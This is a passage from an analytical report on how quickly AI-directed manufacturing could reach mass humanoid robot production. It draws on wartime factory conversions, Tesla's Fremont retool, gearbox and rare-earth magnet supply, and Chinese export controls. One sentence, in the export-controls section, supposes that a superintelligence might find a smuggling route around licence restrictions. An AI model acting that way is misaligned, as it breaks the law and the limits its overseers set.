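| Willow Run, sketch to a bomber an hour | 39 | 7.8 |
| Car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines | 23 | 4.6 |
| Average new aircraft assembly plant, start of construction to full operation | 31 | 6.2 |
| Average combat plane designed after 1938, start of design to 500th plane | 36 | 7.2 |

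At that speed, a factory would reach full production in about five to eight months. This fits the race ending of *AI 2027* fairly well, since superintelligence has half a year to prepare and then about six months to build. The slowdown ending is harder to defend because it allows only four to five months to design the robots and reach production of a million a month. The P-51 fighter, the new combat plane developed fastest during the war, took two years from the start of design to the 500th aircraft, or just under five months at five times the speed. The slowdown ending would have to match that five-month pace while producing far more machines.

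Growth rates across the whole industry lead to a similar estimate. Going from 200,000 robots a year to a million a month is a sixtyfold increase, which would take 33 months at the wartime growth rate of American tank production and 48 months at the rate for fighters. If growth were five times faster, it would take about seven and ten months, respectively. The broad definition of a robot in *AI 2027* would make the target easier to reach.

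If a company worked five times as fast as the arsenal did on its first tank, it would have seven weeks to build a plant, equip it and finish the first machine, and its suppliers would have to work very quickly too. Starting with a car plant would remove the construction work, but the wartime engine factories show that special machinery can take just as long.

If AI management only doubled the wartime speed, full production would take about 12 months in a converted engine factory and about 20 months at a plant like Willow Run. Those times would still fit Aschenbrenner's delay of a few years, but they would be too long for either ending of *AI 2027* unless companies began the work well before superintelligence.

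## Car plants retooled for electric cars and robots today

Refitting a car plant takes much less time now than it did in the war, at least when the new product is another car. Tesla's 2026 switch from cars to humanoid robots at its plant in Fremont, California, is closer to what the short-lag forecasts describe. Tesla stopped making two car models there in May and was building robots in the same space by October, but it expects to need at least another year to reach the output it designed the line for.

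### What a car plant offers a robot maker

A typical car plant has four main workshops. Presses stamp sheet metal into panels, robots weld the panels into a body, a paint shop coats and bakes it, and workers on a moving line fit the motor, wiring, seats and wheels. A humanoid robot consists mostly of small housings around motors, gears and batteries. It has no large metal body to stamp, weld or paint, so its maker has little use for the first three workshops.

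| Part of a car plant | Use in making robots |
|---|---|
| Building, power supply, loading docks | Carry over almost unchanged |
| Parts delivery and stock control | Carry over, with many new suppliers |
| Trained staff | Carry over after retraining |
| Quality control | The methods carry over, but most of the test equipment doesn't |
| Final assembly line | Partly useful, though its conveyors are built to move whole cars |
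| Presses, welding lines, paint shop | Little or no use |

Tesla cleared the Model S and Model X assembly lines at its Fremont plant in 46 days to make room for Optimus robot production, according to *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網. Crews broke up concrete pits, removed robot arms and conveyors, and started laying steel reinforcement. The replacement equipment includes production lines bought in Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components, according to *马斯克发布大合照：特斯拉弗里蒙特工厂Optimus产线或已就绪！* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

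Other companies might reuse more. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026) reports that Foxconn took robots that had been fitting home buttons to iPhones and reprogrammed them to install microchips. But both jobs involve small parts, and an arm built to swing a welding gun around a car body would be poorly suited to putting gears into a robot's finger.

Todd assumed that half of a car plant's capacity would survive conversion. If most of the machinery has to be removed, as it was at Fremont, the old plant's capacity is a poor guide to how many robots the new one can make. Conversion then saves the time needed to put up a building, but the robot maker still has to wait for new machines.

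### Retooling and construction times

Denain and Rivière give these durations, all for projects run by ordinary human managers:

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Full retool of an American assembly plant | 6 to 10 months |
| Ford's Louisville plant, from petrol to electric cars | 8 to 10 months |
| New factory in China, at best | 6 to 9 months |
| New factory in China, usually | 10 to 12 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |

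Ford's Louisville plant is large, with 3 million square feet of floor space, but electric cars still need pressed, welded and painted bodies, so Ford could keep equipment that a robot maker would have to scrap. The best Chinese time is based on Tesla's Shanghai factory, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. A factory in trial production may be making only a few cars, so the eight months don't include the growth stage of the lag.

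Converting a car plant instead of building a new one saves a Western company a year or more, but a Chinese company very little. The car-plant argument that Shulman, Todd and *AI 2027* rely on therefore applies mainly to the United States and Europe. A Chinese company with a finished robot design could build new plants about as quickly as an American one could refit old ones.

### Floor space and staff

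Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They expect that building the plants would take about 40,000 workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000, and that most of the operating staff could train during construction.

Denain and Rivière base their floor space estimate on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the American robot maker Agility. The factory's target is 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it could make about 60% of that, or 0.09 robots a year per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 cars a year per square foot.

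Judging by floor space, then, a converted plant would make roughly one robot for every car it used to make, the ratio *AI 2027* starts from. Todd's weight-based method gave 4.7 to 19 robots per car. At 0.9 robots per car, making a million robots a month would take about 15% of the world's car-making capacity, compared with 3% on Todd's most cautious figures. That is still possible, but many more plants would have to convert at once.

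The staffing estimate is less certain. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab. At the same number of workers per square foot, factories making 10 million robots a year would need nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière expect big factories to need far fewer workers per square foot, as car plants do. If they are wrong, hiring could take longer than refitting the plants, even with AI coaching the new workers.

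### Tesla's Fremont lines

In October 2025 Tesla was aiming to have a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). In late January 2026, chief executive Elon Musk announced that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X and use their space to build its humanoid robot, Optimus. The factory would keep making the Model 3 and Model Y, CBS News' *Tesla will end Model S and X production* reported.

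Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) confirmed that the Fremont line is designed to make a million robots a year and listed it as under construction. It also described a second line in Texas, designed to make 10 million a year in the long term. The news site Electrek reported that Musk expected production there to begin around summer 2027.

The last cars left the Fremont lines in early May. On 2 July, 财联社 put the refit at about four months. Only two months had passed by then, so the figure must include earlier preparation or work still to come. Tesla planned to start Optimus production in late July or August. On 21 October it announced that production had begun and described the line as in "Early Ramp", according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

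The time this took depends on where the clock starts:

| Clock starts at | First production robots | About 20,000 robots a week, on Musk's October estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a million-a-year line, October 2025 | At most 12 months | At least 24 months |
| Decision to end the two car models, January 2026 | At most 9 months | At least 21 months |
| Last cars, May 2026 | About 3 to 5½ months | At least 17 months |

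Tesla was about twice as fast as a normal American retool, measured from when the last cars were made. That fits Kokotajlo's guess that Musk builds things twice as fast as other leading industrialists. Tesla was probably faster partly because it could plan ahead, ordering equipment and preparing the new lines while it was still making cars.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla was making several hundred robots a week by late September. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* describes a roughly tenfold increase in output over a few months. It is unclear how many of these robots came from the converted line. In October, Schurman (2026) reported in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* that the company's next target was 1,000 a week.

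Later that month, Musk told investors that most of the million-a-year line was in place, but that reaching its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing. Lambert (2026) adds in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. In early December, Musk still expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

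If "several hundred" means 300 to 500, output would have to grow 40- to 67-fold to reach 20,000 a week. Doing that in a year would mean doubling output every nine or ten weeks. Once Willow Run had solved its main problems, its output doubled roughly every four months.

Musk's earlier production forecasts give reason for doubt. In January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year. The company missed the target, and a year later he admitted that none of its robots were doing useful work in its factories, according to Electrek. Fortune (2026) reported that he then predicted production would be "agonizingly slow" at first but eventually "insanely fast". Tesla has kept much closer to its schedule for equipment. It promised a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, and it had installed most of the line by October.

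The next stage will be hard for outsiders to follow because Tesla doesn't publish a count of its robots. In *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 易 (2026) writes that Tesla's October report leaves the capacity figure for Optimus blank and gives no output, orders or sales. Tesla's (2026) third-quarter production figures list 464,391 vehicles and no robots. Hale (2026) points out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk gave no number in December either.

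### Why output lags behind the equipment

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk told investors that output would depend on the weakest link in the supply chain. Tesla has settled most of the robot's mechanical and electrical design, but not the hands, 易 reports. Their fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough for constant use. A Tesla engineer also named custom gears as a reliability problem, and Musk wants to be sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month, according to Lambert.

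The lag includes time for design, testing and factory conversion, and Tesla has nearly finished the conversion while design and testing continue. Starting the conversion early saved time, but full production still can't begin until the robot's hands are ready. This supports the view that a good robot design is scarcer than factory space. It also partly supports the argument for a short lag, because if a superhuman AI solved the design problems in 2027, at least one large production line would already be available.

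The first robots will mostly collect training data. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, because it has no robot fleet collecting data as its cars do. If 20,000 robots worked almost continuously, they would record about 155 million hours a year, a little over a fifth of the 700 million hours that Xiaomi's results suggested a robot might need. If Tesla builds the fleet on time, it would partly confirm the assumption in *AI 2027* that there will be large robot fleets by 2027.

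Fremont's output will also test the estimates of how many robots can replace each car. In 2025 Tesla made 53,900 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, including Cybertrucks built in Texas. A million robots a year would be at least 18 for every Model S or Model X made that year. This is close to Todd's figure before he allowed for losses, and about 20 times the ratio implied by Denain and Rivière's floor-space estimate. The old lines may have been running well below capacity, which would make the comparison less extreme. If output levelled off at 100,000 robots a year, the weight method would look far too optimistic.

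### Fremont under faster management

Kokotajlo has given two estimates of how fast a superintelligence could build things, at least twice as fast as Musk and at least five times as fast. At those speeds, Fremont's minimum of 17 months from the last cars to 20,000 robots a week would shrink to about eight and a half months or three and a half months.

The shorter time would fit the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but the longer one would fit only the race ending. The twofold estimate seems more applicable here, because the fivefold one was based on SpaceX's lead over a slower rival, and Tesla's pace already reflects Musk's leadership.

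Both times are for a single plant, which would make about 87,000 robots a month at its full rate. Reaching a million a month would take 12 such plants. They could convert at the same time, but they would all need new production lines at once and parts for 12 times as many robots.

### Announced capacity and robots made

The gap between plans and output is not peculiar to Tesla:

| Factory | Planned robots a year | Recent yearly rate | Share of plan |
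|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million | About 15,000 to 26,000 | 1.5% to 2.6% |
| Agility, RoboFab | 10,000 | About 150 to 500 | 1.5% to 5% |

Tesla's rate is again based on reading "several hundred" a week as 300 to 500, and it includes all Optimus production. RoboFab's low output may be due more to weak demand than to manufacturing problems. Denain and Rivière think that most of today's humanoids can do little useful work, so few companies have a reason to buy thousands of them. A much more capable robot would remove that obstacle, and RoboFab might then fill its unused capacity quickly. Higher demand alone would not solve Tesla's problems with robot hands and suppliers.

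The carmaker Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, and the Chinese carmaker XPeng is developing its own humanoid. Lambert thinks both look at least as far along as Tesla, although Musk says nobody is close. Lambert adds that they face the same problems as Tesla with hands, durability and AI. Like Tesla, they could try out robots in their own car plants before selling them.

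### General Motors' factory of the future

In the 1980s General Motors set out to build a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, that would run without people. Its chairman, Roger Smith, hoped this would help the company keep up with Japanese rivals. The Economist describes the result as "shambolic". The robots couldn't tell one car model from another, fit bumpers or paint properly. Costs ran far over budget, and General Motors eventually closed the factory.

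The company had plenty of money, a strong motive and long experience with the technology, since it had been the first to install a robotic arm two decades earlier, but it lacked a process that worked. Planners who list only buildings, machines and delivery dates can miss this problem, because the faults appear when the machines start handling real parts.

Today's robots have cameras and much better software, so they should easily tell two cars apart. But The Information reports that automated equipment is one cause of problems on Tesla's Optimus lines. A company that introduces a new product and new automation together has to work out which of them is causing each fault.

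Successful automation has often been gradual. A Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, makes about 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers. Its output has doubled every eight or nine years on average. This pace is not an upper limit, because Siemens had no superintelligence or wartime urgency, but the company also had decades to correct its mistakes between improvements.

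The short-lag scenarios can avoid General Motors' mistake by using human workers at first, as Alexander expects, because they can notice a badly fitting part and adjust it. That makes the first million robots easier to build but delays the stage when robots build robots. Factories would still have to automate the work later, one process at a time, while trying to keep production going.

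## The supply of gearboxes, actuators, magnets and batteries

At full output, Tesla's Fremont humanoid line alone would need about 22 million precision gearboxes a year, more than the roughly 17 million the whole world makes. That estimate uses Denain and Rivière's parts list for a fairly simple humanoid. In their study for Epoch AI, they conclude that gearboxes would run short before any other part. Factories outside China could run short of magnets even sooner, because China makes nearly all of them and restricts their export.

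### What a humanoid is made of

A humanoid has a frame, a battery, a computer, cameras, balance sensors and many actuators, the units that move its joints. Each independent movement needs its own actuator, so actuators make up a large share of the parts cost, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025). Tesla's Optimus has more than 28 actuators in its body, plus others in its hands. Adamas Intelligence's *What Boston Dynamics’ Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand* gives an average of 30 to 40 for humanoids so far, and 56 independent movements for the newest Atlas.

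A typical actuator works in four steps:

1. Current from the battery flows through copper coils and turns a rotor that carries permanent magnets.
2. A reducer, or precision gearbox, turns this fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement.
3. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and in some joints a torque sensor measures the turning force.
4. A motion controller compares these measurements with the intended movement and adjusts the current.

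Other actuators push or pull a limb with a screw instead of turning it through a gearbox. In a planetary roller screw, threaded rollers between the screw and its nut spread a heavy load.

Robots use three main types of reducer. In a planetary reducer, several small gears circle a central one and share the load, which suits the thighs. A cycloidal reducer has an off-centre disc that rolls around inside a ring of pins, and is common in elbows. Strain wave gears are compact enough for wrists and fingers. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses it against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. Each turn of the motor shifts the cup by only the difference in teeth:

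reduction = teeth on the cup / (teeth on the ring – teeth on the cup)

With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint.

### How many humanoids today's parts could supply

Denain and Rivière calculate a ceiling for each component:

ceiling = world output of the part each year / number of that part in each robot

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. The humanoid in this estimate needs six, so that is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, and world output of about 2 million a year sets the same limit. The last column below shows how many times output would have to grow to build a million humanoids a month, which is 12 million a year divided by each limit.

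| Part | Humanoids a year from today's output | Growth needed for a million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 12 times |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 10 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8 times |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2.5 million | 5 times |
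| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 3 times |

Humanoid makers could reach these ceilings only if they got every part. Factories also need about 570,000 new robotic arms a year, which use similar gearboxes. Using those gearboxes in humanoids would leave fewer arms for building robot factories.

The data are poor, and the true ceilings could be higher. Denain and Rivière think their output figures for motors, screws and sensors are probably too low because manufacturers publish so little. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told an American government inquiry that comprehensive supply data don't exist, partly because robot companies keep their parts lists private. But even if the gearbox ceiling were twice the estimate, it would allow only a million humanoids a year, a twelfth of the rate in *AI 2027*.

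Cameras and batteries are plentiful because other industries already buy them in large numbers. The world makes 7 billion cameras and about 2 billion kWh of batteries a year. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras. Atlas runs for two to four hours before it swaps its own battery, so a robot working around the clock might need three packs. If each holds 2 kWh, twelve million such robots would use less than 4% of the world's annual battery production. Todd's billion robots a year would need three times that production.

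### The cost of dexterous hands

The humanoid in Epoch's parts list has fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière put the current Optimus at about 50 actuators per hand, and estimate that if enough manufacturers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Tripling the total from 22 to 66 would add 44. If these were all strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of them instead of 12, and the ceiling would be:

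12 million / 56 ≈ 214,000 humanoids a year

The result depends heavily on the hand. Atlas has three-fingered grippers with seven actuators each, which might add only 14 gears.

| Hands | Strain wave gears per robot | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hands, as in Epoch's list | 12 | 500,000, limited by the other reducers |
| Two three-fingered grippers | 26 | 460,000 |
| Three times as many reducers in total | 56 | 214,000 |
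| 50 geared actuators in each hand | 112 | 107,000 |

The table assumes one strain wave gear for every actuator in the hand. Some hands need fewer because they pull the fingers with cords or small screws. But finger gears are much smaller than the other gears, and Denain and Rivière warn that existing suppliers may not have the capacity to make them.

Using good grippers would therefore barely reduce the number of robots that can be built, while hands as complex as those of Optimus could cut production by about four-fifths. Building a million robots a month with 112 gears each would take over 100 times the current output of strain wave gears. The two robot milestones conflict because the robots that best match human dexterity are also the hardest to make in large numbers. Anyone forecasting that both will be reached within a few months has to explain how enough finger gears would be made.

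### How many humanoids companies make now

Analysts disagree about current output. For 2025, Fortune (2026) reports a count of more than 13,000 humanoids from the research firm Omdia, while Epoch estimates 16,000, as does Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. The gap is wider for the first half of 2026:

- Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts just over 22,000 worldwide.
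- Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC.
- Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report more than 40,000 from China alone, as counted by a Chinese industry body.

The analysts probably differ over which machines qualify as humanoids. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint found shipments exceeded 16,000 in the third quarter and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the humanoids Counterpoint counted in the first half.

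Even the highest of these counts is far below the ceiling of 500,000 a year, so a gearbox shortage can't be what limits the industry today. Low demand is a better explanation. More than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count went into entertainment, research or collecting training data, and only 18% into factories and warehouses. IDC (2026) forecasts a little over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Today's gearbox makers could almost supply that many if they had no other customers, so gearboxes become a serious limit only if demand jumps.

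### Three years after a jump in demand

Denain and Rivière's scenario has such a jump at the end of 2027, when humanoid output is about 200,000 a year. Recent figures support this starting point. Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter is equivalent to 64,000 humanoids a year, so output would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027. Over the past year it has doubled roughly every six months.

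Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of fast production before the end of 2030. By then, Denain and Rivière expect one of these yearly rates:

| Humanoids a year, end of 2030 | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, and probably with simple hands |

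Like the higher range from their wartime comparison, these rates assume ample money, ordinary human managers and no robots building robots.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the gearboxes, or reducers. Their makers already plan to double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, which would be enough for the lowest range. The higher ranges require a 10- to 30-fold expansion. This is ambitious but not absurd, since reducers need accuracy only to a few micrometres, about a thousand times coarser than computer chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Chinese suppliers accept low profit margins and work close to the robot companies, so they can correct a design quickly, but their output is still small. The Body Problem, a newsletter on robotics, reports that Shenzhen Han's Motion, an emerging Chinese supplier, produced a little over 80,000 units in 2023, enough for fewer than 7,000 humanoids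 at 12 strain wave gears per robot.

A million humanoids a month is above the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible, even after three years. If AI managers did everything five times faster, as *AI 2027* assumes, those three years would shrink to about seven months, and production would probably still fall short of the target.

The scenario defines robots broadly enough to include self-driving cars, which don't need precision reducers for arms and legs. If a tenth of the million robots built each month were humanoids, robot makers would need enough parts for 1.2 million humanoids a year, only slightly more than the million that existing plans for reducer production would allow in 2028. A mixed fleet is therefore far more believable on this schedule than a million humanoids a month.

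### Magnets in each robot

The strongest magnets for motors contain neodymium and praseodymium, which are light rare earths. Manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium, both heavy rare earths, so that the magnets keep their strength when hot. Terbium works about two and a half times as well as dysprosium but costs over four times as much.

Alden, in *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*, estimates that a humanoid robot contains 2 to 4.5 kg of magnets. Argus Media's *China's Lens to expand humanoid robot capacity* (2025) gives an industry estimate of 3.5 to 4 kg. Adamas Intelligence, in *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*, expects about 4 kg in each advanced robot. Adamas thinks the amount will rise as robots gain joints.

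Alden, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also estimates that the magnets in each robot contain 0.57 to 1.3 kg of light rare earths and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium, a heavy rare earth. Robot makers don't publish the heat rating of their magnets, so he infers it from motors sold for robot joints. Using magnets one heat rating higher or lower could change the amount of heavy rare earths by up to half.

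An electric car has only about 1.4 kg of magnets on average, but they have to withstand more heat, so the car uses as much heavy rare earth as 1.2 robots. Companies would have to build about 26 million humanoids a year to use as much heavy rare earth as all the electric cars sold in 2025.

At Alden's rates, building a million humanoids a month would take about 15% of the heavy rare earths and 13% of the light ones that the world sold in 2024. It would also take 24,000 to 54,000 tonnes of finished magnets a year, compared with about 30,000 tonnes for all electric cars. The world could supply that many robots by diverting material from other uses, though prices would rise. Todd's billion robots a year would need 10 to 12 times the rare earths the world now sells.

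Converting car factories would also free some magnets. If factories made 0.9 robots in place of each electric car, as Epoch's floor-space figures suggest, the cancelled cars would free enough heavy rare earths for the robots, but only about a third to three-quarters of the magnets they need by weight. At Todd's 4.7 robots per car, the cancelled cars would meet a much smaller share of the robots' needs. Converting a petrol car plant would free hardly any magnets.

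### Export controls

In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's rare earths for magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the finished magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. In 2005 it made about half of the magnets.

The risk became clear in April 2025, when China began requiring licences to export seven heavy rare earths and magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers had to cut or stop production. China then granted licences, and exports recovered. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls, which covered five more elements and, for the first time, products made in other countries with Chinese rare earths.

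After a summit with the United States, China suspended the October rules for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. The April 2025 rules are still in force, so exporters of dysprosium and terbium need a licence for each case, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The IEA found that the two metals cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Alden notes that China doesn't restrict exports of refined light rare earths.

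These controls could greatly lengthen the lag for an American robot programme. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President starts the build-up to outbuild China, which would give China a strong reason to refuse licences. A superintelligence in an American data centre couldn't issue the licences itself, and engineering skill wouldn't change that, though it might negotiate a deal or find a smuggling route.

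Crux Investor, an investment site, cites an IEA estimate that China controls 95% of heavy rare earth output. The other 5% would be enough for the rest of the world to make roughly 3 to 7 million humanoids a year if none of it went to other uses, but makers of cars, wind turbines and weapons need the same metals. Crux Investor adds that an American executive order of July 2026 requires defence contractors to stop using critical minerals from China, which will increase competition for supplies from elsewhere.

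### Building mines and magnet plants

A new mine would usually open far too late. Crux Investor, citing data from the research firm S&P Global, reports that the average time from discovering a deposit to producing ore has risen to 17.9 years. Hilotin's *Rare-earth push stalls* gives an average of 29 years for the United States. A determined government could speed up studies and permitting for a deposit that geologists already know well.

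Outside China, refining limits the supply of light magnet metals more than mining does. According to Alden, mines outside China and Myanmar extract about 16 million kg of these metals a year, but refineries outside China process only 7.8 million kg. More refineries could therefore roughly double the supply without new mines. Heavy rare earths are harder to find outside China. Serra Verde in Brazil, which has mined all four magnet metals since 2024, is the only significant source of heavy ones outside Asia.

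Magnet plants take about two or three years:

| American project | Announced | First production | Planned output, tonnes a year | Humanoids it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth, South Carolina | June 2026 | April 2028 | 6,400 | 1.4 to 3.2 million |
| MP Materials, all plants including its new "10X" | July 2025 | From 2028 for 10X | About 10,000 | 2.2 to 5 million |

The first row uses figures from Clean Power Press (2026), and the second from S&P Global. Together the two companies could supply magnets for 3.6 to 8.2 million humanoids a year, but the US Department of Defense has the rights to everything 10X produces for ten years. The department might release magnets for a robot programme that it considered vital to national security.

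The wait for specialised machinery is likely to delay further plants. The IEA found that few companies outside China make the equipment for refining metals and making magnets, and that deliveries can take several years. Only one supplier outside China sells machines for grain-boundary diffusion, a process that adds heavy rare earths only where a magnet needs them and often halves the amount required. Its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. Alden's estimate of 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium per robot assumes that manufacturers use this process, so a company without it might need twice as much.

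### Designing around a shortage

Robot makers don't have to wait for every part to become plentiful. They can change the robot:

| Change | What it saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger motors with very little gearing | Precision reducers | Up to 4.5 kg of magnets per robot |
| Higher gear ratios | Magnets, down to about 2 kg | Better reducers |
| Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths | Most rare earths | Motors about 30% heavier, and too bulky for fingers |
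| Magnets with a lower heat rating | Up to half the heavy rare earths | Joints must run cooler |
| Wheels instead of legs | Leg reducers and roller screws | Stairs and rough ground |
| Grippers instead of hands | Small strain wave gears | Jobs that need several fingers |

The first two changes conflict. Chinese humanoids tend to use large motors with little gearing because magnets are cheap there, while Western ones tend to use smaller motors with strain wave gears. An American company that ran short of reducers could copy the Chinese design, but it would need roughly twice as many magnets, which are harder for it to get. Alden, drawing on work with his colleague Amelia Michael, argues that precision reducers do not hold back Western robotics. His claim is compatible with Epoch's results at current output but would be a poor guide to a boom in which production grew 100-fold.

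Even if every type of reducer could be swapped for any other, all 17 million would supply only about 770,000 humanoids at 22 per robot, about 50% more than the present ceiling. Removing joints would help more. In January 2026, the Chinese company Galbot launched a two-armed robot on wheels for factories and warehouses, where floors are flat and legs add little. Denain and Rivière also expect much of the early demand to come from warehouses and light manufacturing, and most of that work doesn't need human-like hands.

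Ferrite magnets look like the best response to a ban on rare-earth magnet exports. They suit most joints, and the hands contain only a small share of a robot's magnets, so a maker could keep the rare-earth magnets for the fingers. Motors without magnets are less suitable because a joint would need a constant current just to hold its position, which drains the battery and produces heat. These motors work better in cars, and using them there would leave more magnets for robots.

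Japan has shown that substitution can work across a whole economy. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and industry developed ways to use less of them, and the country's demand fell to 30% below its 2010 level. They had years to do this, and humans ran the research.

### What AI engineers could speed up

AI engineers could save the most time by redesigning robots. They could design several versions of a robot around whatever motors and reducers suppliers had in stock, then choose a different gearbox for each joint as supplies changed. A human team would struggle to manage so many versions. AI could also help new magnet makers gain the practical knowledge they lack, although the IEA points out that much of this knowledge is empirical, so somebody would have to make and measure trial batches.

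The AI-directed human labour described in *The Industrial Explosion* could help a gear factory reduce scrap, leave fewer machines idle and train night shifts faster. But the factory would still have the same machines, and building a million humanoids a month would require 24 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now.

Carmakers could help, because automatic transmissions also contain planetary gears and the industry makes them by the million. Robots need gears with much less play between the teeth, but if AI designers could use software to correct for looser gears, transmission plants might become the most useful part of the car industry to convert. Physical Intelligence has already achieved precise work with simple grippers, which is some evidence that software can make up for cheaper hardware.

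In his comment on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Kokotajlo argued that it is not enough to name a bottleneck without asking how severely it limits production. Epoch's ceilings can be used to test his own forecast of a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. With the simple humanoid in Epoch's list, reducer output would have to rise 2,000-fold, doubling every 33 days, and the light rare earths would run out long before production reached that level. The forecast could come true only if superintelligence invented a robot that needed very few of these parts. Kokotajlo allows for that, since he takes nanotechnology seriously and doubts that anyone can set an upper limit on the speed of progress after superintelligence. For a million robots a month, the gap is small enough that existing wheels, grippers and ferrite motors might close much of it.

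An AI company or a government could also stockpile materials and parts before the first superhuman AI researchers arrive. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of their exposed imports of magnet rare earths and magnets for a net cost of around $200 million, a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend on chips. Refined metal would stay useful whatever the final motor design, but gearboxes bought that early might not fit the robot that the AIs eventually designed.

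## How far better engineering can shorten prototyping and testing

A manufacturer can't order the right gearboxes or finish its production line until the robot's design has settled. Tesla has installed most of its line at Fremont but is still changing the robot's hands. Settling a design takes repeated rounds of building a machine, testing it and changing it. A superhuman engineer would speed up the thinking in each round, but would have less effect on the time it takes to cut a gear or test it until it wears out.

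### The development cycle

Cars and humanoids go through much the same steps:

1. **Design.** Engineers draw the parts and simulate how they will behave. Nearly all of this is thinking.
2. **Prototype parts.** Suppliers machine, mould or print each part. Much of the time goes on waiting for a free machine.
3. **Assembly.** Technicians build a few prototypes and find out what doesn't fit.
4. **Testing.** The team runs the prototypes until something breaks. Durability tests consist almost entirely of elapsed time.
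5. **Redesign.** Engineers work out why it broke, change the design and order new parts.
6. **Production trials.** The factory builds the product with its final tools, to check that every copy comes out the same.

Carmakers separate design validation, which shows that a design works, from production validation, which shows that the factory can make it consistently. *Tougher road tests to raise NEV quality control* (Cao, 2026) quotes the president of Beijing Hyundai warning that skipping either harms quality.

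Published durations cover different stretches of the cycle:

| Stretch | Time |
|---|---|
| Car, concept to launch, established carmakers | 40 to 50 months |
| Car, concept to launch, new Chinese electric-car makers | About 24 months |
| Car, digital model to physical production, Nissan's estimate | About 12 months |
| Figure 02 humanoid, first working robot to testing in a car plant | Up to 6 months |
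| Figure 02 humanoid, first working robot to daily work on the line | Up to 10 months |

The last two rows come from *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, an account by the American robot maker Figure of its trial in South Carolina. The robots loaded sheet metal for welding in ten-hour shifts and ran for more than 1,250 hours in total. The forearm failed most often. It had to fit three independent movements and their electronics into a small, hot space. For its next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. A better engineer might have seen that a crowded forearm was risky, but Figure needed months of real shifts to learn that it was the weakest part of the robot.

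### The limit set by a fixed share

If a share p of the development schedule can't be shortened, development can speed up by a factor of at most 1/p. The same limit applies to factory conversion. A fivefold speedup therefore requires the fixed share to be 20% or less.

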